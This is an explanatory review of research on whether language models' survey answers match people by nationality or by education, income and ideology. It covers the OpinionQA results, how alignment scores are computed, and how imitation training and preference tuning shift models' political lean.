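# Education, income, ideology and nationality as predictors of whose opinions language models match

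## What does it mean for a model to match one group's opinions?

A large language model is a computer program that has learned to produce text by training on a very large amount of it. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. To find out what opinions the models express, researchers often ask them questions from opinion polls, such as whether gay couples should be able to adopt or how worried the respondent is about climate change. The models' answers are closer to some people's than to others', but researchers disagree about who those people are.

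One account is that language models match the opinions of Westerners. Much of their training text is in English, and many of the companies that train them are American, so it would be unsurprising if their answers resembled those of people in the United States or Sweden and differed from those of people in Egypt or Bangladesh.

On the other account, nationality matters less. Models' answers resemble those of educated, better-off and liberal people wherever they live, and the training that turns a raw model into an assistant strengthens the resemblance. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, reported a similar pattern when comparing models with Americans. Differences in nationality could not have produced it, because everyone in their surveys lived in one country.

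Nationality and social position are hard to separate as explanations because Western countries have many educated, well-paid liberals. A model that matched graduates equally well everywhere would probably still match Norway better than Niger on average. The two explanations lead to different predictions for individuals, such as a professor in Lagos and a Danish warehouse worker who left school at sixteen. The model should match the Dane better if nationality explains the match, and the professor better if social position does.

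### Base models and assistants

Developers first train a model only to predict the next piece of text. The result, called a base model, is poor at conversation. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) shows how the base version of Llama 3.1 completes "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It names George W. Bush, then continues with internet gambling law, plant breeders' rights and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3, which has had further training, names Bush, gives his dates in office and stops.

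That further training is called post-training, and it has several parts. In one, developers show the model example answers to imitate. In another, preference tuning, people or another model compare several answers to the same request and judge which is better. Unlike example answers, these judgements also show the model what to avoid. Developers commonly use them to train a reward model, a separate model that scores any new answer roughly as the judges would have, and then adjust the assistant until its answers score higher. Lambert describes a third part, which rewards the model for getting checkable problems right. Nobody can check an answer about abortion in that way, which is one reason people tend to suspect preference tuning of shaping models' opinions. But Santurkar and colleagues list several groups who influence the result: the internet users who wrote the text, the crowd workers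 who gave feedback, and the developers who made the decisions.

### Where the word WEIRD comes from

People who favour the Western account often say that models are WEIRD: Western, Educated, Industrialized, Rich and Democratic. Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan (2010) used the label in *The Weirdest People in the World?* to criticize their own field, psychology. They cited a count of leading psychology journals from 2003 to 2007 in which 96 percent of the subjects came from Western industrialized countries, home to 12 percent of the world's population. Researchers then presented the results as facts about people in general. Henrich and his co-authors reviewed comparative evidence, from optical illusions to bargaining games, and concluded that these subjects were often outliers and so a poor basis for generalizing about humans.

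Japan and South Korea are educated, industrialized and rich, three of the five traits in WEIRD, but they aren't Western. Researchers still often use the word as a synonym for Western, a habit that Qi, Papyshev and colleagues, in *Whose Values Prevail?*, set out to correct. Henrich has objected to analyzing the letters separately, since he meant the term to raise researchers' awareness and not as a theory. Qi and colleagues note his objection but still give each of 64 countries and territories a separate figure for each letter, such as average years of schooling for Educated and national income per head for Rich. With all five figures in one analysis, only Western and Rich predicted how well an older OpenAI model, GPT-3.5 Instruct, matched a country's values, and Rich was the stronger predictor.

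All five letters of WEIRD describe societies rather than individuals, so this is not necessarily evidence for the second account. The Danish warehouse worker lives in a WEIRD society and the Lagos professor does not, whatever their own schooling and pay. National averages cannot show whether a model that matches rich countries well is matching their prosperous residents or people there at every income level.

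The 2010 paper's last comparison is within a single country, between university-educated Americans and other Americans. On several measures, the educated group is even more unusual than the rest. For instance, they base their moral reasoning almost entirely on personal autonomy, while less educated Americans also appeal to community and divinity. Henrich and colleagues note a similar split between liberals and conservatives, and suggest that psychology's usual subjects may be "outliers within an outlier population". Both accounts of language models therefore have a precedent in the same paper.

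### From a survey question to a score

To measure a match, researchers need a question, answers from both the model and the group, and a way to compare them. The group's answers are easy to get because a polling organization has already asked thousands of people and recorded their schooling, income and politics. Researchers can use this data to calculate what share of liberals, for example, chose each option.

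Researchers also need the model's share for each answer. Santurkar and colleagues showed the model each question with lettered options and recorded the probability it gave to each letter as the next token. They ignored all other continuations, set refusals aside, and rescaled the remaining probabilities to sum to one. Another method is to ask the same question repeatedly and count the answers. Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, asked ten commercial models each question 20 times and kept each model's most frequent answer. Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Emulate or Estimate?*, let models reply in their own words, as if in an interview, and used a second model to sort the replies into the survey's options.

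Grief-Albert and colleagues also asked models what percentage of people would pick each option. This tests what a model has learned about a population, which may differ from the answers the model gives itself. Base models came closer to the real public than post-trained models when the researchers counted replies, but post-trained models generally came closer when the researchers asked for percentages. A claim that a model "matches" Republicans could rest on either method, so readers should check which one the researchers used.

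Readers should also check whether the researchers steered the model, meaning they told it to answer as a particular kind of person, such as a Democrat or an average person in Canada. Answers given without such an instruction are called default answers, and the two accounts are about these. A model that can imitate a conservative passably when told to may still answer like a liberal by default.

The comparison between the model's answers and the group's should take into account that most survey options have an order, such as from "a great deal" down to "not at all". Suppose everyone in a group answers "a great deal". A model that always says "a fair amount" is nearly right, while one that always says "not at all" is as far off as possible, yet some common ways of comparing distributions would rate the two as equally bad. Santurkar and colleagues therefore chose the Wasserstein distance, which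 is the least work needed to turn the model's distribution of answers into the group's. Work here means the share of answers moved, multiplied by the number of options they move across.

With ordered options there is a short cut, which Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026), in *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, use. Add up each set of shares as a running total from the first option to the last, take the gap between the two totals at each option (ignoring the sign), and sum the gaps. The alignment score is then

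**score = 1 − Wasserstein distance ÷ (number of options − 1)**

The divisor is the largest possible distance, which occurs when the whole group is at one end of the scale and the model is at the other. A score of 1 is therefore a perfect match and 0 is a complete mismatch. Researchers average the score over all the questions. Czolgowski and Iyasele call it the standard metric in the field. It treats the options as equally far apart, so the step from "strongly agree" to "somewhat agree" is as big as the step from "somewhat agree" to "somewhat disagree".

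Here is an invented example. The question is whether the government should do more to reduce differences in income.

| | Strongly agree | Somewhat agree | Somewhat disagree | Strongly disagree | Running totals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liberals | 60% | 25% | 10% | 5% | 0.60, 0.85, 0.95, 1.00 |
| Conservatives | 15% | 25% | 30% | 30% | 0.15, 0.40, 0.70, 1.00 |
| Model | 80% | 15% | 5% | 0% | 0.80, 0.95, 1.00, 1.00 |

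The gaps between the model and the liberals are 0.20, 0.10, 0.05 and 0, which sum to 0.35. Dividing that sum by 3 and subtracting the result from 1 gives a score of 0.883. The gaps between the model and the conservatives are 0.65, 0.55, 0.30 and 0, which sum to 1.50 and give a score of 0.500.

The liberals and conservatives in the table score 0.617 with each other, using the same calculation that gives the model 0.500 with conservatives. So this model is further from the conservatives than the liberals are. Santurkar and colleagues make the same kind of comparison with real groups to judge whether a model's score is low.

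### Absolute and relative match

The liberals' absolute match with the model is 0.883. Their relative match is how that figure compares with other groups' figures, and the liberals' figure is 0.383 higher than the conservatives'. A group's absolute match can rise while its relative match falls, or the reverse.

Suppose the base version of another model answers the same question 35/25/20/20. It scores 0.783 with the liberals and 0.833 with the conservatives. After post-training it always picks "somewhat agree", and the scores drop to 0.733 and 0.650. The liberals' absolute match has worsened, but their relative match has improved from second place to first. Santurkar and colleagues found the same pattern with real income groups, whose scores all fell while their order reversed.

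Part of a drop like this comes from a lack of variety in the model's answers, not from taking sides. People in any group disagree with each other, so a model that always gives one answer loses points even when that answer is popular. A model that always chose "strongly agree", the answer most of the invented liberals give, would score only 0.800 with them. Real models also lack variety. In the free-text interviews that Grief-Albert and colleagues ran, the post-trained models' replies were 8 to 14 times as similar to each other as the base models' replies, measured by overlap in word pairs. A high score can also mislead. A model that spread its answers evenly over all four options would score 0.917 with the invented conservatives without leaning either way. The survey method has other faults that could distort the scores.

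Both accounts are claims about relative match. A chatbot can match liberals, or Americans, poorly and still match them better than it matches any other group. Wightman and colleagues therefore report how far each group's score is above or below a model's average for all respondents, then average that difference over their ten models. The models' averages ranged from 0.581 to 0.745, so raw scores would partly have reflected which model a group was compared with.

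### What a better predictor has to do

Saying that education, income and ideology predict the match "better" than country means that you can predict how well a model matches a particular person's opinions more accurately from that person's education, income and ideology than from their country.

To test this, each person needs a score. When a person and a model each give a single answer, the Wasserstein distance is just the number of steps between them on the scale. Wightman and colleagues take that number, divide it by the number of options, subtract the result from 1 and average over the questions. (They divide by the number of options where Santurkar and colleagues divide by one fewer, so their worst possible score on a four-option question is 0.25 and not 0. The two papers' figures are not directly comparable.)

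The usual measure of prediction is variance explained, or R², the share of the differences between people's scores that a piece of information accounts for. For example, two countries might each have one well-paid graduate and one low-paid worker who left school early. In the first country the graduate scores 0.70 and the worker 0.60, and in the second they score 0.68 and 0.58. The national averages, 0.65 and 0.63, are so close that country explains only about 4 percent of the variance, and social position explains the other 96 percent. If the first country's pair had scored 0.70 and 0.68 and the second's 0.60 and 0.58, the percentages would be reversed.

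In real data, the result depends a good deal on who is in the sample. Nationality explains nothing in a survey of one country, because everyone shares it, and a table of national averages hides the differences between individuals. Most of the evidence for the two accounts comes from one of these two kinds of data, so each account has mostly been tested where it has the advantage. A fair comparison needs the same respondents, from several countries, with their personal details attached. Wightman and colleagues made one using 50,116 people in 30 countries who took part in the European Social Survey, a long-running study of attitudes. They predicted each person's score from country alone, from 15 personal characteristics alone, and from both together. They also tested the predictions on people they had left out of the fitting, since a long list of characteristics will always seem to predict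 well on the data used to fit it.

Country and social position overlap, so it matters how well they predict a model's match when used together. Suppose each explains 20 percent of the variation alone. If together they explain 22 percent, they carry largely the same information, and there may be little basis for saying which one is responsible. If together they explain 40 percent, they are separate influences, and neither explanation can replace the other.

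Researchers have had a similar, older disagreement about people. According to Wightman and colleagues, Fischer and Schwartz argued in 2011 that values vary much more within countries than between them, while Akaliyski and colleagues argued in 2021 that nations shape values more strongly than demographic differences within them do. If Fischer and Schwartz are right, the second account of language models is more plausible at the outset, because there is more variation within countries for a person's circumstances to explain. That wouldn't be enough to establish the account, since a model could still match some nations on exactly the questions where nations differ.

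Some researchers classify people's ideology as left or right by their answers to questions about taxes or gay rights. If they then compute the alignment score from similar questions, ideology will predict the score well partly because they have counted the same opinions twice. Asking people to describe their own politics reduces this overlap but doesn't remove it. Education and income don't have this problem, so comparing them with country is a cleaner test, even if they predict less.

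## Which Americans did the first large survey benchmark find that models match?

The claim that language models match the opinions of educated, better-off liberals goes back largely to OpinionQA, a set of 1,498 multiple-choice questions that Santurkar and colleagues published in 2023. They used it to compare nine models with 60 groups of Americans. Base models came closest to people with low incomes and little schooling, while OpenAI's latest post-trained models came closest to liberals, graduates and people with high incomes. Summaries of the paper usually leave out other results in its tables of group scores, some of which change what the finding means.

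### The questions and the models

The questions come from 15 polls that the Pew Research Center, an American polling organization, ran between 2017 and 2021. Pew recruits its panel from randomly chosen home addresses and tries to include households without internet access. Each poll had between about 2,500 and 10,200 respondents. The subjects include guns, driverless cars, race, gender, family life, privacy, trust in science, inequality and foreign policy. Santurkar and colleagues defined their 60 groups by 12 facts about each respondent, such as income, schooling, religion, party and self-described ideology, from "very conservative" to "very liberal". None of the 12 is occupation, so social position here means only education and income.

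Quite a few of the questions ask about respondents themselves rather than their opinions, such as how many of the guns in their home are loaded, how often they worry about debt, or whether "physically strong" describes them. A language model has no home, debts or body, so a match on one of these questions is weak evidence of its views. These questions may distort the income results in particular, because a person's answer often depends on how much money they have.

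Four of the nine were base models: ada and davinci from OpenAI, and j1-grande and j1-jumbo from AI21 Labs, an Israeli company. The other five had been post-trained: text-ada-001, text-davinci-001, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 from OpenAI, and j1-grande-v2-beta from AI21. OpenAI announced in *GPT-4 API general availability* that it would withdraw all six of these OpenAI models in January 2024. The results are therefore a historical record that outsiders can no longer reproduce.

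Santurkar and colleagues read a model's answer from the probabilities it assigns to the option letters. In one example, they ask text-davinci-003 how much easy legal access to guns contributes to gun violence. The log probabilities of the four options are −0.6, −0.8, −13.4 and −14.8, which convert to probabilities of 0.549, 0.449 and two numbers very close to zero. After rescaling these so that they sum to 1, the model's answer is 55 percent "a great deal" and 45 percent "a fair amount".

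The method works best when the model puts most of its probability on the answer letters, as post-trained models generally did. Some base models put much less there, though Santurkar and colleagues reported an average of 30 percent or more, which they considered enough to be meaningful. Refusals were a smaller problem than users of later chatbots might expect. When "refused" was an option, text-davinci-003 gave it about 2 percent of the probability, close to the 1.5 percent of people who chose it, while davinci gave it about 14 percent.

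### Every group's score fell

These are the alignment scores for davinci and text-davinci-003, the base model and the post-trained model that people most often compare.

| Group | davinci | text-davinci-003 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 | −0.111 |
| Conservative | 0.773 | 0.683 | −0.090 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 | −0.087 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 | −0.053 |
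| Very liberal | 0.768 | 0.711 | −0.057 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 | −0.109 |
| $30,000–$50,000 | 0.790 | 0.698 | −0.092 |
| $50,000–$75,000 | 0.784 | 0.702 | −0.082 |
| $75,000–$100,000 | 0.781 | 0.705 | −0.076 |
| $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 | −0.069 |
| Less than high school | 0.801 | 0.684 | −0.117 |
| High school graduate | 0.790 | 0.690 | −0.100 |
| Some college, no degree | 0.790 | 0.700 | −0.090 |
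| Associate's degree | 0.789 | 0.699 | −0.090 |
| College graduate | 0.780 | 0.710 | −0.070 |
| Postgraduate | 0.775 | 0.716 | −0.059 |

Every group, including those by age, race, religion and region, is further from text-davinci-003 than from davinci, even liberals and the rich. The distance grew least for liberals, graduates and the nonreligious. The smallest fall was 0.046, for atheists, and the largest was 0.117, for people who did not finish high school.

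The match with the American public as a whole also fell. In *The Politics of Language Models*, the education company DeepLearning.AI reported overall scores of 0.791 for davinci and 0.700 for text-davinci-003. All 60 demographic groups matched the whole public better than any of the nine models did. The average group scored 0.949, and the least typical scored 0.865.

As the absolute scores fell, the order of the groups reversed completely by income and almost completely by schooling. The change by ideology was less clear. All four base models matched moderates best. Three matched conservatives slightly better than liberals, by between 0.004 and 0.014, while the fourth, davinci, matched the two equally well to within 0.001. By party, davinci already scored higher with Democrats (0.781) than with Republicans (0.769). Stanford HAI's *Assessing Political Bias in Language Models* (2023), the university's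 own summary of the research, nevertheless describes models trained only on internet text as biased toward "less educated, lower income, or conservative points of view".

### Ideology, schooling and income compared

The gaps behind the description "liberal, educated and wealthy" differ considerably in size. For text-davinci-003, liberals scored 0.060 higher than the very conservative, postgraduates scored 0.032 higher than people who left high school early, and the top income bracket scored 0.016 higher than the bottom one. Later papers sometimes omit ideology, the largest of the three gaps. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026), for example, summarizes the result as disparities by education, religion and socioeconomic status.

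The ranking depends somewhat on which groups you compare. "Very conservative" is one end of an opinion scale, while "under $30,000" includes students, pensioners and low-paid workers of every political view. Comparing liberals with people who call themselves "conservative" rather than "very conservative" reduces the ideology gap to 0.038, about the same as the gap between Democrats and Republicans (0.039) and not much more than the education gap.

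The earlier model, davinci, matched liberals and the very conservative almost equally, but it matched postgraduates 0.026 worse than people who left high school early. Text-davinci-003 matched postgraduates 0.032 better than early leavers, a change of 0.058. The gap between liberals and the very conservative also changed by 0.058 between the two models, and the income gap changed by 0.040. Ideology made the most difference to whom text-davinci-003 matched, but schooling made as much difference as ideology to how the two models differed.

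A gap of 0.060 on a scale from 0 to 1 is modest, but it can contain large disagreements on a minority of questions, because the scores are averages over all the questions and the groups largely agree on most of them. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) needed OpinionQA questions on which the most common answer differed between two groups, and ended up with 200 for party, 156 for education and 104 for religion.

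The order of the answer options does not seem to explain the pattern. When Santurkar and colleagues repeated the test with the options shuffled, text-davinci-003's gaps were slightly larger, at 0.069 for ideology, 0.039 for education and 0.018 for income.

### Which models changed, and after what training

The next table gives the same three gaps for all nine models. A positive number means the model matched liberals better than the very conservative, the top income bracket better than the bottom one, or postgraduates better than early school leavers.

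| Model | Training | Ideology | Income | Schooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ada | Base | −0.013 | −0.026 | −0.035 |
| davinci | Base | +0.002 | −0.024 | −0.026 |
| j1-grande | Base | −0.019 | −0.031 | −0.039 |
| j1-jumbo | Base | −0.005 | −0.031 | −0.034 |
| j1-grande-v2-beta | Post-trained | +0.010 | −0.023 | −0.023 |
| text-ada-001 | Post-trained | −0.006 | −0.011 | −0.015 |
| text-davinci-001 | Post-trained, imitation | +0.018 | −0.006 | −0.002 |
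| text-davinci-002 | Post-trained, imitation | +0.033 | +0.006 | +0.016 |
| text-davinci-003 | Post-trained, with preference tuning | +0.060 | +0.016 | +0.032 |

Santurkar and colleagues write that OpenAI's post-trained models as a group match liberal, well-educated and high-income people, and they note that these people resemble the crowd workers OpenAI had hired. The table supports the claimed match for only two of the four models. Text-ada-001 leans the same way as the base models on all three measures, and text-davinci-001 is close to neutral on income and education.

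AI21's post-trained model is the exception that Santurkar and colleagues mention. It still matched poorer and less educated people best, much as the base models did. But it is also the only post-trained model that they list as made from one of the base models in the study, j1-grande. Compared with j1-grande, its gaps by income, education and ideology all moved in the same direction as OpenAI's. j1-grande matched conservatives better than liberals, while the post-trained model matched liberals slightly better. The scores themselves changed little, falling from 0.805 to 0.778 for the very conservative and rising from 0.786 to 0.788 for liberals. So post-training need not lower a model's match with every group. However, AI21 disclosed little about its methods, and j1-grande itself may have had some instruction training, so this pair is weak evidence about the cause.

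Comparing davinci with text-davinci-003 is weaker still, because text-davinci-003 was not made from davinci. According to *A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models* (2023), OpenAI built text-davinci-002 on code-davinci-002, a different base model whose training data included billions of lines of computer code. Text-davinci-003 is an improved version of text-davinci-002. The OpinionQA study did not test code-davinci-002, so some of the difference in the first table may have existed before any post-training.

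Comparing text-davinci-002 with text-davinci-003 is a better way to judge the effect of preference tuning. Santurkar and colleagues list version 002 as trained to imitate human-written answers. OpenAI trained version 003 with a reward model based on human comparisons. The order of the groups had already reversed in version 002. In version 003, the gaps for ideology and schooling roughly doubled, and the income gap grew from 0.006 to 0.016. If the descriptions of the training are complete, preference tuning enlarged a lean that was already there. However, this is one pair of models from one company, which may have changed other things between versions.

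### One answer where people give several

Text-davinci-003 scored low in large part because it gave more than 99 percent of the probability to a single option on most questions. On a question about Joe Biden, for instance, it gave over 99 percent to approval. No large group of Americans, including Democrats, is that united.

Santurkar and colleagues tested whether text-davinci-003 was unlike people or was giving some group's most popular answer every time. They took each ideological group's real answers on contentious topics and sharpened them mathematically, so that nearly all the weight fell on the group's most common choice. They then compared the models with both the real and sharpened answers. Text-davinci-003 was unusual in matching the sharpened views of liberals and moderates. Santurkar and colleagues describe this result as almost a caricature of those groups. A researcher who looked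 only at the most common answers would have concluded that the model represented Democrats very well, and would have missed the Democrats who disagree with their party's majority.

The certainty might also account for some of the reversal by income and schooling. Suppose two groups favour the same answer on a four-option question, but one group's answers split 40/30/20/10 and the other's split 70/20/10/0. A model that spreads its answers evenly scores 0.833 with the divided group and 0.633 with the more united one. A model that always picks the favourite scores 0.667 and 0.867. The order reverses even though both groups' opinions stay the same and the second model picks the answer both favour. If less educated Americans give more varied answers than postgraduates do, a move from spread-out answers to certain ones would produce the reversal in the table without the model shifting towards either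 group's opinions.

The model with the highest scores for nearly every group was ada, which at 350 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) was by far the smallest of the four base models. Its high scores probably came from spreading its answers widely, which raises the score, rather than from the best understanding of American opinion. For ideology, the sharpened comparison is good evidence that text-davinci-003 does favour liberal answers. Santurkar and colleagues report that comparison only for political groups, so the case for income and schooling is less secure.

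### Different groups on different topics

A model that matches liberals best on average may match other groups better on some topics. Santurkar and colleagues sorted the questions into 23 broad topics and found the group each model matched best on each one. They then calculated how often this was also the model's best-matched group overall, averaging over traits such as income, religion and ideology. Text-davinci-003 scored 0.575, meaning that its best-matched group was the same as its overall one on a little over half of the topics. The base models scored between 0.562 and 0.622, and text-ada-001 scored lowest, at 0.388. The researchers call the opinions the models express a patchwork, and add that people's views are often inconsistent too.

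The best-known exception is religion, where both text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 matched conservatives best. This topic includes questions such as whether it is bad for society that fewer Americans belong to an organized religion. The result for text-davinci-003 differs from its overall pattern, since across all topics it matched agnostics (0.716) and atheists (0.713) better than Protestants (0.694). But only 12 of the questions concern religion, so there is little evidence for this exception.

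The number of questions per topic also affects the overall scores, because every question counts equally. The benchmark has 165 questions about gender and sexuality, 73 about guns and only 4 about abortion. A benchmark with more questions on religion and fewer on gender would probably have found a smaller liberal lean in the same models. Education may be less sensitive to the choice of topics. Santurkar and colleagues found that the models trained with reinforcement learning, the method behind text-davinci-003, were strongly consistent in which level of schooling they matched.

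### The groups that no model matched well

The paper also found that all nine models poorly matched the opinions of people aged 65 and over, widowed people, Mormons and people who attend religious services often. The poor match with the first two groups has become one of the paper's most repeated findings because those groups appear in its abstract.

The base models show real but modest differences by age, marital status and religion. Davinci scored 0.770 for people aged 65 and over and 0.795 for those under 30, and 0.777 for widowed people and 0.795 for those who had never married. These differences nearly vanish for text-davinci-003. It scored 0.698 for the oldest group, 0.700 for the youngest, and slightly lower than both for people aged 50 to 64. It scored 0.694 for widowed people and 0.698 for married people. Its score for Mormons, 0.696, was slightly higher than its score for Protestants.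 Only frequent worship still made a visible difference, with a score of 0.689 for people who attended services more than once a week and 0.705 for those who attended a few times a year.

All of these groups scored higher with text-davinci-003 than people who had not finished high school (0.684) or the very conservative (0.661), so age and widowhood mattered little for this model compared with education and ideology.

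The study examines one trait at a time, so it does not separate traits that overlap. Many widowed people are also over 65, for example, and a well-paid liberal with a doctorate affects the scores of three groups. Its tables therefore can't show whether income matters among people with the same education and politics.

### Everyone lived in one country

OpinionQA cannot compare social position with nationality, because Pew polled only people living in the United States. Its closest measure to nationality is citizenship. With text-davinci-003, noncitizens scored 0.705 and citizens 0.700, so the model matched citizens no better than noncitizens. But the noncitizens also lived in the US, and their answers poorly represent those of people in Mexico or India. Scores also varied little by region, from 0.695 in the South to 0.704 in the Northeast.

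Santurkar and colleagues limit their conclusions to the US population, point out that many societies differ from WEIRD ones, and call for equivalents of OpinionQA in the rest of the world. Their results show that a model can match some residents of a Western country noticeably better than others, which an explanation based only on nationality would not predict. They don't show how large those differences are compared with the differences between countries. American postgraduates scored 0.716 with text-davinci-003. Egyptian postgraduates might have scored the same, or lower than any group of Americans, but OpinionQA can't distinguish these possibilities because it only covers Americans.

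## Does preference tuning move newer models the same way?

OpinionQA included very few pairs of the same model before and after post-training. Several companies now publish both a base model and the assistant they made from it, so researchers can put the same questions to each. On party and ideology, they mostly find, as Santurkar and colleagues did in 2023, that post-training makes a model's answers more liberal. They disagree about how much of this shift preference tuning causes, and they have hardly studied education and income.

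### Three models placed among American voters

*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest comparison. The researchers asked the base and post-trained versions of Falcon 3, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 7B 46 policy questions on subjects such as abortion, guns and health care. The questions came from the 2022 Cooperative Election Study, a survey of about 60,000 American voters. Each version answered every question ten times, five with "support" listed first and five with "oppose" first, and the researchers kept its most common answer.

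The comparison places models and voters on a single line using principal components analysis. This method gives each question a weight, adds up each person's weighted answers to get a score, and chooses the weights that spread the scores out the most. Americans who agree about guns tend to agree about health care too, so the line runs from Democrats to Republicans. Strong Democrats average −3.06 on it and strong Republicans about +4.2. The line accounts for 32 percent of the variation in people's answers, so two voters with the same score may still disagree on many questions.

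Post-training moved all three models towards the Democratic end, and it did so again with questions from the 2024 survey.

| Model | Points moved, 2022 questions | Points moved, 2024 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 3.4 | 3.0 |
| Falcon 3 | 2.9 | 2.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.0 | 1.6 |

On the 2022 questions, the post-trained versions all ended near −2.75, just short of the average strong Democrat. The base versions of Qwen and Falcon were close to the middle. Llama's was already at −1.73, between weak and strong Democrats, so it moved less. On the 2024 questions, the three post-trained versions ended between −1.84 and −2.66, around the strong Democrats' average of −2.53.

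Aldahoul and colleagues also placed 41 deployed models on the 2022 line, and all of them fell on the Democratic side. Claude 4.6 Sonnet, one of the least liberal, was slightly to the right of the average weak Democrat. Four models, including GPT-4o, were well to the left of the average strong Democrat.

Post-training also made the three models' answers more consistent. The researchers counted each conservative answer as +1 and each liberal one as −1, then took the variance, which is 0 for someone who always takes the same side and 1 for someone who splits evenly. The median voter scored 0.79, equivalent to taking one side on about 73 percent of the questions. Strong partisans averaged 0.61, or about 81 percent. The base models were at least as inconsistent as the median voter, and the post-trained ones were about as consistent as strong partisans. This adds less than it seems to, because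 when answers can only be +1 or −1, the variance depends entirely on how many fall on each side, so any model that moves from the middle to the left will look more consistent.

The study compares models before and after the whole of post-training, so it can't show what preference tuning did by itself. The researchers also told the models to pretend to be a US voter, which is a mild form of steering, so the answers are not strictly default ones. This instruction probably matters little for the deployed models. Among the 33 that usually took a position, answers with and without it agreed well, with an average Cohen's kappa of about 0.7 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect). Asking models to answer "as an LLM" made more difference, and several then refused. The researchers ran these checks only on deployed models, not on the base versions, which are harder to interpret.

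### Base models are hard to place

A base model in the middle of the line may favour liberal policies on some questions and conservative ones on others, or it may not be responding to the content of the questions. Aldahoul and colleagues dropped a fourth pair, Mistral Nemo, because the base version chose the first option listed on every question. In *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs* (2025), the base version of another open model, OLMo, answered "no" to all 1,222 questions. If a questionnaire mixes left-wing and right-wing proposals, such response patterns can make a model look centrist.

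The three models that Aldahoul and colleagues kept gave the same answer more than 85 percent of the time when the order of the options changed. This rules out a strong preference for the first option, but not a tendency to say "support" whatever the policy.

Results also depend on the wording of the prompt. Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Only a Little to the Left*, had 11 models reply in their own words to political statements, some of them from the World Values Survey, a long-running international study. They used three versions of each statement and ten ways of introducing it. In all three families where they tested both base and post-trained models (older versions of Falcon, Llama and Mistral), the post-trained models were further left. The base models averaged close to zero, but their scores varied widely with the wording. The base version of Llama 2 7B scored as moderately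 left-wing with an introduction that asked for its opinion, and strongly right-wing with one that included "please respond". The post-trained models mostly varied less. The direction of the shift is therefore better established than its size.

There is also some evidence that the lean begins before post-training. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, tested OLMo 3 at four stages, from base model to finished assistant. They used 239 statements from European voting-advice websites, each in 72 versions. The model leaned the same way on policy at all four stages, for instance towards more welfare spending and environmental protection and against tighter limits on migration. The base model's lean was weaker, and in two of the eight policy areas it was too weak to distinguish from no lean. This fits the result for Llama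 3.1 70B better than the results for Qwen and Falcon.

Post-training also makes models more likely to give neutral answers, which a choice between "support" and "oppose" can't show. In *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026), which tested models on politicians' social media posts, neutral answers rose from 3.1 to 22.1 percent between the base and post-trained versions of Gemma 3, from 0 to 11.4 percent for Llama, and from 5.1 to 16.2 percent for Qwen 2.5. A model can therefore become more liberal when it has to choose while also becoming more likely to avoid choosing.

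### Imitation or preference tuning?

*Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) investigates which stage of post-training changes a model's opinions. The researchers trained base versions of Llama 3 and Qwen 3, first on example answers and then on preferences. They repeatedly tested the models during training with 550 questions on 11 topics, and used GPT-4o to classify the replies as support, neutral or oppose.

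Most of the change came from training on the example answers, and it happened quickly. When the smaller Llama model was trained on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with an OpenAI model, the neutral share of its replies on immigration rose by 0.38, with almost all of the increase in the first tenth of training. When the same model was trained on Alpaca, a set of machine-written examples, support for immigration rose by 0.15 and neutrality hardly changed. Both datasets were built to teach models to follow instructions, not to hold any view on immigration.

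Bhatia and colleagues then applied three preference-tuning methods with two widely used datasets, and concluded that this tuning rarely changes the opinions a model already expresses. They think this is because the preferred and rejected answers in such datasets differ mostly in style. When they tuned on pairs of answers they had written to openly disagree, direct preference optimization (DPO) moved the model's support for immigration by 0.53, while another method left it almost unchanged.

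"Rarely" may be too strong, because with one of the standard datasets, two of the three methods raised support on climate change by 0.20 and 0.27, a larger shift than Alpaca produced in support for immigration. The results suggest that ordinary preference tuning moves opinions less than imitation does, but they are weaker evidence that it leaves opinions unchanged.

This differs from OpinionQA, where the gaps between ideological groups roughly doubled from text-davinci-002 to text-davinci-003. The two findings are compatible if OpenAI's preference data contained clearer disagreements about opinions than the public datasets do, but nobody outside the company can check this because the data is private.

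A reward model can also have strong preferences that the assistant trained with it doesn't pick up. Ryan, Held and Yang (2024), in *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, used the reward model behind an assistant called Starling to score answers to 554 questions about countries, such as which has the best flag. The resulting ranking of countries was very close to Americans' ranking in a 2023 Gallup poll (a correlation of 0.85). But Starling's ranking had little in common with the reward model's and stayed close to those of other models built on the same base. Ryan and colleagues suggest that preference tuning has little effect on subjects that don't come up during tuning.

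### Training on one side's answers

If the training signal consistently favours one side, the effect can be drastic. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) used questions about everyday decisions, such as whether to plan a trip in detail or leave it open, where both answers are reasonable but reflect opposite values. For each of six pairs of opposite values, they trained one copy of a model towards each value.

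After imitation training, the copies of Llama 3.1 gave the favoured side's answer on nearly all the questions they had not seen, including those about work and family, which the researchers had left out of the training. Dierking and colleagues call this default collapse. The copies also became nearly impossible to steer. Llama could take either side on request on 88 percent of the questions before training and on 0.9 percent afterwards. The change was milder when the models wrote their own replies instead of picking an option. Their default replies averaged about 6.1 on a seven-point scale where 4 is balanced and 7 is wholly on the trained side.

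For preference tuning, the researchers simulated groups of raters with different levels of agreement. With the strongest training, the model took the raters' side on 92 percent of questions when they were unanimous. It took the majority's side on 93 percent when raters split 75 to 25, and on 70 percent when they split 55 to 45. With the weakest training, none of the three groups had much effect. These percentages are approximate because the preference-tuned models often put less than half their probability on the answer letters. Still, they suggest how a moderate majority among raters could become a nearly uniform opinion in the model.

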